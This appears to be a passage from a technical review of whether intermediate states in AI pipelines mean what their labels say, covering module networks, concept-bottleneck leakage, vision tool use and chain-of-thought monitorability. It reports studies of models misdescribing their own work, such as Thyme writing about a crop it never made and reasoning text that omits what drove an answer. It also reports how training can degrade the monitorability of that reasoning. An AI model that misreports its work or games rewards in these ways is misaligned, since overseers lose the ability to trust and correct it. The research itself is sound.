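These values depend on the averaging method. Subramanian and colleagues calculated F1 for each example and then took the mean. An example gets a low F1 if either its precision or its recall is low, which is how the flexible network could average 0.39 on both precision and recall but only 0.11 on F1. Pooling all the examples first gives 0.11 for the flexible network and 0.38 for the best one. Averaging over individual uses of each module gives 0.39 and 0.55. If modules lose no precision for selecting boxes that partly overlap the right ones, the scores are 0.25 and 0.62. The two networks rank the same each time, but the gap between them varies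 a lot.

The best network scored much higher on common objects than on less common ones. Its find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Its relocate module, which moves from an object to something related to it, such as from a dog to its tongue, scored lower than the flexible network's. The targets for relocate are small, covering 7 per cent of the image on average, compared with 19 per cent for find.

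### How work moves between modules

Training on final answers rewards the network as a whole, regardless of which module does which part of the work. Subramanian and colleagues identified several ways that work can end up in the wrong module.

**A later module can do an earlier module's work.** The flexible count module receives the visual features, so it can find the dogs itself, and training then does little to improve the find module. Plain addition has no parameters, so training can correct a wrong total only by changing the probabilities being added. Using addition raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 but reduced accuracy by 2.8 points. The compromise module treats the boxes as points in a graph and learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore those with low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to visual features. It was as faithful as plain addition and recovered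 1.2 points of the lost accuracy.

**A word's representation can contain the rest of the sentence.** LXMERT encodes each word in the context of the others, so the vector for "car" in filter[red](find[car]) may already express "red". This leakage can lead find to select only the red cars, leaving nothing for filter to remove. In one example, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas in the picture were eating. The remedy was to blank out every word that a module wasn't supposed to use before encoding the rest. With the compromise count module, this raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy from 69.6 to 67.3 per cent.

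The other two causes come from the text network, whose results were as follows.

| Version | Answer score (F1) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with shortcut module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, without shortcut module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Example programs, supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

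**A shortcut module can bypass the others.** Subramanian and colleagues gave some versions a module called extract-answer, which predicts the answer directly from the encoded passage. It helps with questions that the other modules can't handle. But whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training, and the encoder learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing extract-answer improved the cross-entropy from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points.

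**A module can take over the work of one that is missing.** To answer a question about the longest touchdown, the network should use find to select all the touchdowns and find-max-num to pick the longest. Without find-max-num, find has to select the longest touchdown directly. Including a module for every basic step fixes this, but requires knowing the steps in advance.

The numbers for this last cause are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Subramanian and colleagues write that faithfulness deteriorated to 8.4 without the sorting and comparison modules. That is worse than the 6.5 scored with supervised module outputs, but better than the 11.2 scored by the ordinary network with example programs. The paper doesn't specify which network the modules were removed from. If that network's module outputs were unsupervised, removing the two kinds of module made the remaining ones more faithful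 on average. A follow-up experiment on questions about longest and shortest events, described below, gives stronger evidence for this kind of shift.

Training on example programs didn't solve the problem either. The network trained on them had the worst cross-entropy in the table, so learning the right sequence of modules doesn't guarantee that the modules do the right things.

### Supervising the intermediate outputs

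The most direct remedy is to train modules on the outputs they should produce. For the image network, Subramanian and colleagues pre-trained the find and filter modules on simple questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which people had already drawn boxes around the objects. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. For the text network, they used rules to generate approximate labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. The faithfulness score, for which lower is better here, improved from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answers got slightly better.

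Modules that received no labels of their own also improved. The score for the find module fell from 13.7 to 7.6, and the score for filter fell from 16.9 to 10.7. One possible reason is that find can no longer compensate for the number module's mistakes once the number module has to do the job its name says.

The main drawback of supervising modules is the need for labels. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) describes a more thorough form of supervision, in which each module has its own training loss. Early in training, modules mostly receive the correct intermediate results as input, and later they increasingly receive each other's predictions. However, the method could not extract correct outputs for every type of module. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of this kind of system, describes a trade-off between restricting modules, which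 reduces their capacity to learn, and supervising them, which requires extra annotation. It also cites a module network for image segmentation whose modules mostly behaved as intended, although one became a preprocessing step for the others.

#### Asking for consistency

In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) found a way to improve modules without labelling their outputs. Three of them had worked on the 2020 study, and the team reused its DROP annotations, so this is more a follow-up than an independent replication.

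The method uses pairs of questions that share a step. "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both begin with find[field goals], so find should select the same words for each. Training adds a penalty for any difference:

penalty = KL(p_1 ‖ p_2) + KL(p_2 ‖ p_1)

Here p_1 and p_2 are the outputs of find for the two questions, and KL is the divergence used earlier for activation patching. Computing the penalty doesn't require the correct output, or even the answer to the second question, so Gupta and colleagues could generate extra questions automatically, such as "What were the field goals?".

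Overall cross-entropy fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5. This experiment used a different set of training questions from the 2020 study, so 46.3 shouldn't be compared with that study's 11.2.

They also ran a smaller experiment with only longest, shortest and counting questions. It shows work moving between modules more clearly than the 8.4 does.

| Penalty applied to | Longest and shortest (F1) | Counting (F1) | Cross-entropy |
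|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Without the penalty, the `find` module selected only the longest or shortest field goal. This worked for those questions but trained `find` poorly for counting, which needs all the field goals. Pairing only longest and counting questions with their generated partners didn't help much, because `find` could be consistent by selecting the longest field goal every time. Once shortest questions were paired too, the easiest way to be consistent was to select every field goal. The score for longest and shortest questions barely changed, so nobody could have diagnosed the fault from those answers.

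### Why correct answers are not enough

Research on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, helps explain why restricting the count module was only a partial remedy. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose a network detects pedestrians and red lights, and a fixed rule decides whether to stop. If the network always swaps the two labels, the car still stops exactly when it should, so training on more correct decisions would not fix the labels. The mistake would matter only if another rule used one of the labels by itself, for instance to sound the horn at pedestrians.

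*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut and defines it as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that training on answers alone cannot, in general, identify the correct concepts. The rule in the car example has no trained parameters and takes only the labels as input, much like a count module that adds probabilities. A simple final stage therefore doesn't guarantee that the earlier stages are faithful. Some tasks do rule out the wrong assignments, and a varied mix of questions makes this more likely, as in the field goal experiment.

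### Do faithful modules handle new questions better?

If the find module really finds things, it should also work in programs that were absent from training. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on images in three ways. They trained on short programs and tested on longer ones, trained on programs with at most one filter module and tested on programs with two or more, and tested a combination of modules that never appeared together in training. The more faithful networks did no better on these tests, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

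The result on text was very different. The network trained on questions that require a maximum or a "greater than" comparison, and was then tested on questions that require a minimum or "less than". Given the correct programs, it scored 32.3 F1 without supervision of its modules' outputs and 78.3 with it.

The text split may be a better test of the kind of fault these networks had. A find module that directly selects the longest touchdown can't be used to find the shortest, while longer programs about images may not expose a comparable fault. The best image network was also only moderately faithful, so the comparison may have been too weak to reveal a benefit from faithfulness. But the supervised text network had extra labels, which might have helped it in ways unrelated to faithfulness.

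Gupta and colleagues avoid that last problem because their penalty adds no labels for answers or module outputs. With correct programs, the penalty raised the score from 42.1 to 54.7 on unfamiliar arithmetic questions and from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that filter events before choosing the largest or smallest. When the network had to predict the programs itself, the penalty raised these scores from 29.5 to 47.2 and from 55.6 to 62.3, respectively. The test sets were small, but the results agree with the earlier one on text. No comparable evidence exists for images.

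### Visual programs and tools since 2025

In newer systems, a language model often writes the program, and the modules are vision models already trained for their own tasks. This removes one cause of unfaithful modules, because modules that aren't trained together can't learn to do each other's work, but they can still make mistakes. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) examined 100 examples from each of three datasets by hand and found that most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. For the question "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?", one model gave a probability of 0.69 to "no" when asked whether the laptop was plastic, which made the final answer wrong. Inspecting errors doesn't show how often a correct answer depends on a faulty step.

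*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) automates the checking by running each program and using the intermediate values to label the steps as correct or incorrect. But *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that combine code and images, finds that most evaluations are still indirect. They check whether the final answer is right, the code runs or the tool calls follow an expected pattern. A system can pass all of these checks without having looked at the relevant part of the image.

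Other systems let a vision-language model crop and enlarge parts of a picture before answering. The crop is a stage state that anyone can look at, and its role is similar to that of find, so it should contain the object in question. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large images. They asked GPT-4o whether each crop showed the object. It found the object in at least one crop for 57 per cent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's. A third model, Thyme, usually wrote about a "cropped image" without having made one.

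*FaithEyes* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for each tool call increases the number of calls without making their results more useful. Hou and colleagues instead trained a model, CodeV, with a reward for crops that contain relevant evidence, a form of supervision of intermediate outputs. CodeV's rate of faithful tool use was about 1.3 to 2 times that of the other tool-using models, with similar or better accuracy.

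#### A good crop that the model misreads

In a later audit, *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a fault at the next step. They replaced each model's first crop with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop that missed it, then checked whether the model's next response correctly described the target as present or absent.

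| Model | Denied a target that was present | Reported a target that was absent | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTWI (Zhao and colleagues) | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes reported the target almost regardless of what the crop contained. CodeV did the opposite, and it also denied seeing the target in 84.1 per cent of its own crops that contained it. The reward had taught CodeV to crop the right region, but the stage meant to describe the crop was unreliable. Scoring one module can therefore give a misleading impression of the whole chain.

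Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions. The three older models used tools on more than 94 per cent of questions, but the tools improved accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage points and sometimes reduced it. When the researchers repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without tools on one benchmark rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, while the share of irrelevant crops in which it reported the target rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent. A model that can answer without zooming is rewarded whether or not it interprets the crop correctly.

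FaithTWI was therefore trained on questions that it currently answered better when given the correct crop, and rewarded for skipping the tool when it didn't need it. It was also more accurate than the older models, so faithfulness did not reduce accuracy here. But the paper's comparisons only modestly support the explanation about training questions. The model still described 91.9 per cent of the crops correctly without the selection of questions and the extra reward, but only 51.9 per cent without an initial round of training on 1,000 worked examples. Those examples, which came before the main training, included correct responses to a first crop that missed the target. Direct demonstrations of the intermediate step seem to have mattered more than the choice of questions.

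### What would settle the question

Subramanian and colleagues found an accurate network with unfaithful modules, which disproves the claim that modules always do the jobs they are named for. It is still unclear whether developers can make modules reliably faithful with a practical number of labels and without losing accuracy.

A module network would provide convincing positive evidence if it matched a non-modular network's accuracy and came close to the upper bound for every type of module, including the equivalents of relocate and safety pins. It would have to do so over several training runs, and on objects and programs absent from training. The researchers would need to score the examples with correct answers separately, because faults go unnoticed in those. They should also replace faulty module outputs with the annotators' and check that the wrong answers become right.

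If restricted modules with plenty of labels still became less faithful whenever training made the network more accurate, the trade-off would be a property of the approach rather than of the particular networks researchers have tried. The evidence so far is mixed. In the image network, the most faithful version was less accurate than the least faithful one, but in the text network and FaithTWI, faithfulness and accuracy improved together.

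## Does a state carry more information than its label says?

In the llama example, the vector for one word leaked information about the rest of the sentence. A stage can also leak information to the next one through small differences between numbers that a person would read as meaning the same thing. Hardly anyone disputes that leakage happens, but researchers disagree about how much harm it does and whether to try to remove it.

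### Two birds with wings

In an invented example, a concept bottleneck model, which predicts its answer from named concepts alone, has to tell two bird species apart. Its only concept is "has wings", which is true of both species. The model gives "has wings" a score of 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.99 for every bird of species B.

A person reads both scores as "yes". The next stage can convert them to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spread out probabilities close to 1, giving 2.3 and 4.6. If it then outputs "B" whenever the log-odds are above 3.5, it classifies every bird correctly, even though the displayed explanation, "this bird has wings", is the same for both species.

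Joint training encourages this because it improves the answer while raising the concept error only slightly. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −ln(score), so lowering a score from 0.99 to 0.91 raises the concept error from 0.01 to 0.09, while the error in the answer falls from 0.69, the penalty for a coin toss, to almost zero. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same trade-off for an animal classifier. The classifier could score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. The next stage could then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two scores, even though both animals have fur and a tail.

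Rounding each score to yes or no removes the signal, because both birds then have a score of 1 and the next stage can't distinguish them. If the species are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

Leakage also interferes with corrections. Suppose an expert looks at a bird of species A, sees that it has wings, and raises the wing score from 0.91 to 0.99. The expert is right about the wings, but the model changes its answer to B. Koh and colleagues may have seen something similar in the joint model whose answers got slightly worse when they gave it the true concepts.

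*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c is the true concept values and ĉ is the model's scores. H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing only that the bird has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty about its species. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit before rounding and zero after.

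### How researchers found leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottleneck models with a single concept on the knee X-ray task. One concept contains only limited information about the severity of arthritis, so a model that relied on it alone should do about as well as one given the radiologists' value for that concept. The table shows the root mean square error on the 0–3 scale.

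| Model | One concept (lowest to highest error across ten concepts) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and it hardly mattered which concept they had. Each single-concept model must have encoded much of the severity grade in a number labelled, for example, "bone spurs". Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential models similar to the true concepts, because their concept stage was trained without the answers. But the sequential model had a lower error than the true concept in nine of the ten cases, which suggests that it leaked a little too.

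Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird photographs. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. These maps are weaker evidence because all birds of a species have the same concept labels in this dataset, so a network can infer leg colour from anything that identifies the species. They also suspect that the mapping methods are poorly suited to bottlenecks.

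Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the correct value was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to decide from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Since the true concepts were the same for every image, the second network should have been right half the time, but its accuracy was 69 per cent.

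The scores were useful because a concept score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no. A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, and its "is 4" score will then be higher, even if both scores are close to 0. The "is 4" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

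Another of their experiments used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the correct answer was yes if at least two were true. The model had labels for only two of the concepts. Those two settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ, and the answer then depends on the third. A network given the true values of the two labeled concepts had an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two scores had come to carry information about the third concept and could predict it with an AUC of about 0.75.

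Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an extra, unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot didn't reliably capture it and the labelled scores remained mixed. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, since uncorrelated variables can still be informative about one another. Rounding didn't fully solve the problem either, because many yes-or-no answers together can narrow down what an image looks like. A moderate number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than the researchers expected.

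### What rounding costs

Havasi and colleagues compared "soft" bottlenecks, which pass on probabilities, with "hard" ones, which pass on only yes-or-no values. Their hard model samples 200 lists of these values according to the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting answers. Its final stage is trained on the true concept values, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the probabilities. The results are for the task with 200 bird species.

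| Version | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model with λ = 0.01 got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 per cent of photographs, yet it named the species correctly in 82.1 per cent. The 0.1 per cent exaggerates how inaccurate the concepts were, because a single mistake counts as a failure. A model that got each concept right 94 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would score about the same. But the other soft models scored 46 to 48 per cent, so the low λ did make the concept predictions much less accurate.

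The hard model was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the best soft one. The concept list was complete, so missing concepts can't explain the gap. Havasi and colleagues attribute it to the hard model predicting each concept separately, so that it can't learn that fur and scales don't occur together. When they let each prediction depend on the earlier ones, the gap shrank to one point. They made a similar change to a model that scores hospital patients' risk, and its accuracy rose from 46.6 to 48.5 per cent, slightly above the best soft model. The change also increased the time for each pass through the training data from 27 to 173 seconds.

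The comparison on birds doesn't fully isolate the effect of rounding, because the soft models' final stage was a weighted sum, while the hard models had a small neural network, which may have helped them. Still, the experiment shows that rounding doesn't have to reduce accuracy much if the concepts cover the task.

### Measuring leakage

The formula for leakage requires two uncertainties that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the model's scores. The estimated leakage is how much lower the second classifier's error is than the first's.

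They tested the method on artificial data, where they could control how much extra information the scores contained. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as they reduced that information. But the estimate also depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. The estimate of leakage will also be too low if the classifier misses information that is subtly encoded, a problem that probes share.

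*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the answer, then predicts the answer from only the least relevant ones. If the model's scores for these concepts predict the answer better than the true values do, the scores must carry information beyond the concepts' values. The paper's measure is the average of this advantage as more concepts are added.

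A low score on such measures can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain how it reached the answer. These figures come from one training run per design.

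### Removing the extra information

One remedy is to penalize concept scores for carrying extraneous information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that two such penalties reduced this leakage on three image datasets and in every architecture tested. One deliberately difficult test removed the concept groups most informative about the answer, which strongly encouraged leakage.

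*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single bottleneck with a tree of smaller ones, each using a few concepts to make one part of the classification. The paper argues that if an image arrives as a list of d numbers from which a linear classifier can separate the classes, a single bottleneck of random, meaningless concepts will probably preserve that separation once the number of concepts is proportional to d. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts' meanings matter when the concept list is long. A tree with ten branching points would need about ten times as many random concepts to do the same. This makes one route for leakage harder, but it doesn't prove that a tree of trained concepts won't leak.

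Neither remedy can supply information that the concept list lacks. In the two-species example, a model that stops leaking has to guess.

### The case for letting some information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a state normally carries more information than its label describes. People can rarely list every concept a task needs, and labelling them all is expensive. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognize reptiles. If users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, the model has to get the missing information from something other than the labelled concepts.

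One way to provide it is an explicit side channel, which gives the final stage some unlabelled values along with the labelled concepts. The model could then score "has wings" at 0.99 for both birds and put the difference between them in the side channel. An expert could confirm that a bird has wings without changing the model's answer, and a person reading the explanation would know that part of it was missing.

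Havasi and colleagues had built such a model in 2022, with 100 unlabelled yes-or-no values for the bird task. Trained on only some of the concepts, it matched the accuracy of a leaky joint model, and correcting its concepts still improved its answers. Users could also turn the side channel off, in which case a small network filled in its likely values from the concepts alone. They proposed a completeness score to show how much the model needs the side channel:

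C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here x is the input, and C is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts provide. If the concepts provide 1.5 bits and the concepts and photograph together provide 2 bits, C is 0.75. In the two-species example, C is 0.

Side channels don't always preserve the effect of corrections. Koh and colleagues had warned about this, and Espinosa Zarlenga found that some models with large side channels barely responded when concepts were corrected. The proposed solution adds one term to the joint training objective:

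λ_int × error in the answer with all concepts set to their true values

This term, weighted by λ_int, trains the final stage to work with corrected concepts. Training then puts little pressure on the side channel to duplicate those concepts, so it can carry the information they leave out. Havasi and colleagues had also trained their final stage on true concept values, which may be why their side channel caused no problems.

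In the main test, the models had only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a model with a side channel of 500 numbers and the extra training term identified 73.3 per cent. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937 respectively. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five, about as many as two independently trained bottlenecks shared (4.45). Without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.01.

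This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the labelled concepts in a similar way to the ordinary bottleneck, but less convincing evidence that the two are equally interpretable. The comparison leaves out 517 of the leaky model's 522 inputs, and a gain of 26 percentage points suggests that those inputs decide many of the answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its answers with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is reasonable if the user wants accurate answers and the ability to correct them, but a partial explanation helps less if the user needs to know why the model gave a particular answer.

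#### When a true correction makes things worse

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The side channel must hold whatever the concepts miss, and information about each concept must stay in that concept's own part of the state. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that corrections can still do harm when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both. In their construction, when a concept is wrong with probability 0.01, the model misses the first condition by only 0.08 bits and meets the second exactly. Yet replacing the predicted concept with the true one can increase the average squared error by any amount.

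An invented X-ray case shows how such harm can arise. Suppose a bone spur should add one point to the severity grade. The model misses the spur, but its side channel adds a point that makes up for the mistake. If a radiologist then marks the spur, the concept and the side channel each add a point, and the grade is one too high.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections, because the final stage also has to use the concepts properly. The proof shows that corrections can fail to be useful even when the final stage is the best possible one for the inputs it normally receives.

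Verghese and colleagues also object, more practically, that the extra training term covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, while a real user might check three out of several hundred. In their experiments, the term reduced harm from full corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones, and the harm tended to be greater in models with less complete concept lists. They added a penalty for any correction along the way that increases the error. Together, the two terms made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller while preserving accuracy. A model with leakage can therefore still benefit from corrections, but developers have to train it for the kind of correction that users will make.

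### When the state is written text

Some systems pass ordinary text from stage to stage. A program may call a language model several times and include each reply in the next request. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Such text seems readable by design, because it consists of words people already know. Choosing a word discards most of the information in the hidden vector that produced it, much as rounding 0.91 and 0.99 to 1 discards the difference between them.

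Separate calls may share only text, but within a single run, each step can also draw on the model's stored states for earlier tokens. Text can leave out something that affected the answer. Even if every sentence in a chain of thought is clear, it may not be an account of how the model reached its answer, though readers tend to label it as one. For example, the vision model Thyme wrote about a "cropped image" without having made one.

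On an easy question, a model's written reasoning may be incomplete because the model settles on an answer internally and then writes a justification. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that the text could also omit important influences on the answer when the model couldn't do the task without writing out its steps, so people can't assume the text is trustworthy on such tasks. The cause of these omissions is still unknown, and the tests covered only harmless behaviour. A model could also get full marks under the paper's scoring by naming every possible factor as an influence.

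*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate reasoning on two simpler properties, legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). These ratings are easy to collect. But a legible and complete argument can differ from the computation that produced the answer, so the ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. They also don't account for a model that changes its reasoning strategically.

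#### Why training can make the text less informative

The same paper advises developers not to train models on its ratings. Training on a rating can improve the rating without improving what it was meant to measure. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write better-looking reasoning while its answers depend on the same things as before. The reasoning would then be less useful for finding faults.

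In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The written reasoning of current models often contains useful information, but it may not continue to as training methods change.

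Leaving the written reasoning out of the reward removes only the most direct pressure on it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways training can affect the reasoning. Developers may accidentally let it affect the grade. The same model also writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training that changes how it writes answers may change how it writes its reasoning. The paper adds another cause, a reward that doesn't match what the developers want. A move to latent thoughts would remove the written steps altogether.

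This resembles joint training of a concept bottleneck with a small λ. Both kinds of training improve a final score and put little or no weight on whether the intermediate state means what people think it means. The comparison is limited because a language model learns its vocabulary from an enormous amount of human writing before this training begins, so its words have much more firmly established meanings than concept scores do.

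### What would settle the question

Most leakage measures show that extra information is available, but not that the next stage uses it. A more direct test would change a state without changing its label and check whether the answer changes. For the two birds, researchers could replace 0.91 with 0.99. For written reasoning, they could reword a step without changing its meaning and let the model continue from there. If such changes rarely affected the answers, people could rely on the labels for most purposes.

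Whether leakage is harmful depends on how a model's predictions change when people correct a few concepts at a time. The case that leakage is benign would be strong if models with side channels nearly always improved after such corrections, even on images unlike those in training and when the expert sometimes made mistakes, but weak if corrections made predictions worse again whenever the data changed. Comparison with a matched control that has the same concepts but no side channel would show how much the extra information adds to accuracy.

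The most informative experiment on written reasoning would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the reward depending on the reasoning text for only one copy. Researchers could then change factors known to affect the answers and compare how often each copy mentions them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. It arranges the conditions in a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where the problem began. Regular reports could reveal a decline in monitorability from one model to the next, but without a controlled comparison they might not identify which part of the training caused it.

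## Do later stages use what can be decoded?

A leaky state carries information that its label omits. The opposite problem arises when a researcher decodes information from a state but later stages ignore that information. Latent thoughts, the hidden vectors that a language model feeds back to itself in place of written steps, make a good test case. If a vocabulary projection of one thought shows "30", the model may have calculated 30 and used it to reach the answer, or the number may have no effect on what follows.

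### How Coconut and CODI work

Most of the tests concern two training methods. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In its latent mode, the model feeds its last hidden state back as the next input instead of turning it into a token. One marker opens latent mode after the question, and another closes it after a fixed number of these states, or "thoughts". Later positions can attend to the question as well as to the thoughts, so the design doesn't force the model to use the thoughts.

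Training starts from written solutions. One arithmetic question says that Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and asks how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is

10 × 3 = 30

5 × 8 = 40

30 + 40 = 70

At first the model learns to write all three steps. Then one or more thoughts replace the first step, later the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. Training scores the model only on the text after the thoughts. Hao and colleagues point out that this pushes a thought to help predict what comes next, not to compress the step it replaced.

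CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, introduced, trains a single model in two roles at once. As the teacher, the model reads the question and learns to write the solution. As the student, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. Training minimizes

α × teacher's error + β × student's error + γ × mismatch

The mismatch is the difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"), averaged over all layers. The teacher's state at that colon reflects the written steps, so the student has to reach a similar state through its thoughts. Shen and colleagues leave out the last written step during training because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. CODI also passes each thought through a small two-layer network before feeding it back.

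Neither method specifies what any particular thought should contain, but both groups reported recognizable contents. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles built from statements such as "Every yerpus is a yimpus". Solving one requires finding a path from a named individual to the right category. They suggested that a thought can hold several possible next categories at once, and that the model rules out dead ends as it goes. This would resemble breadth-first search, which follows all routes one step at a time. Shen and colleagues found intermediate results in CODI's thoughts on arithmetic problems, as if the model were using the thoughts as a scratchpad.

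### Cutting the thoughts short

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first tested whether latent reasoning models need their thoughts. They trained Coconut and CODI models with six thoughts each, using GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B as base models. The tasks were the arithmetic set GSM8k-Aug and two logic sets, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. They inserted the closing marker after zero to five thoughts and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. For models that reason in writing, they removed whole steps instead.

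The table gives the average share of the reasoning after which the answer no longer changed.

| Task | Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8k-Aug | Llama | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA | Llama | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA | GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA | Llama | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

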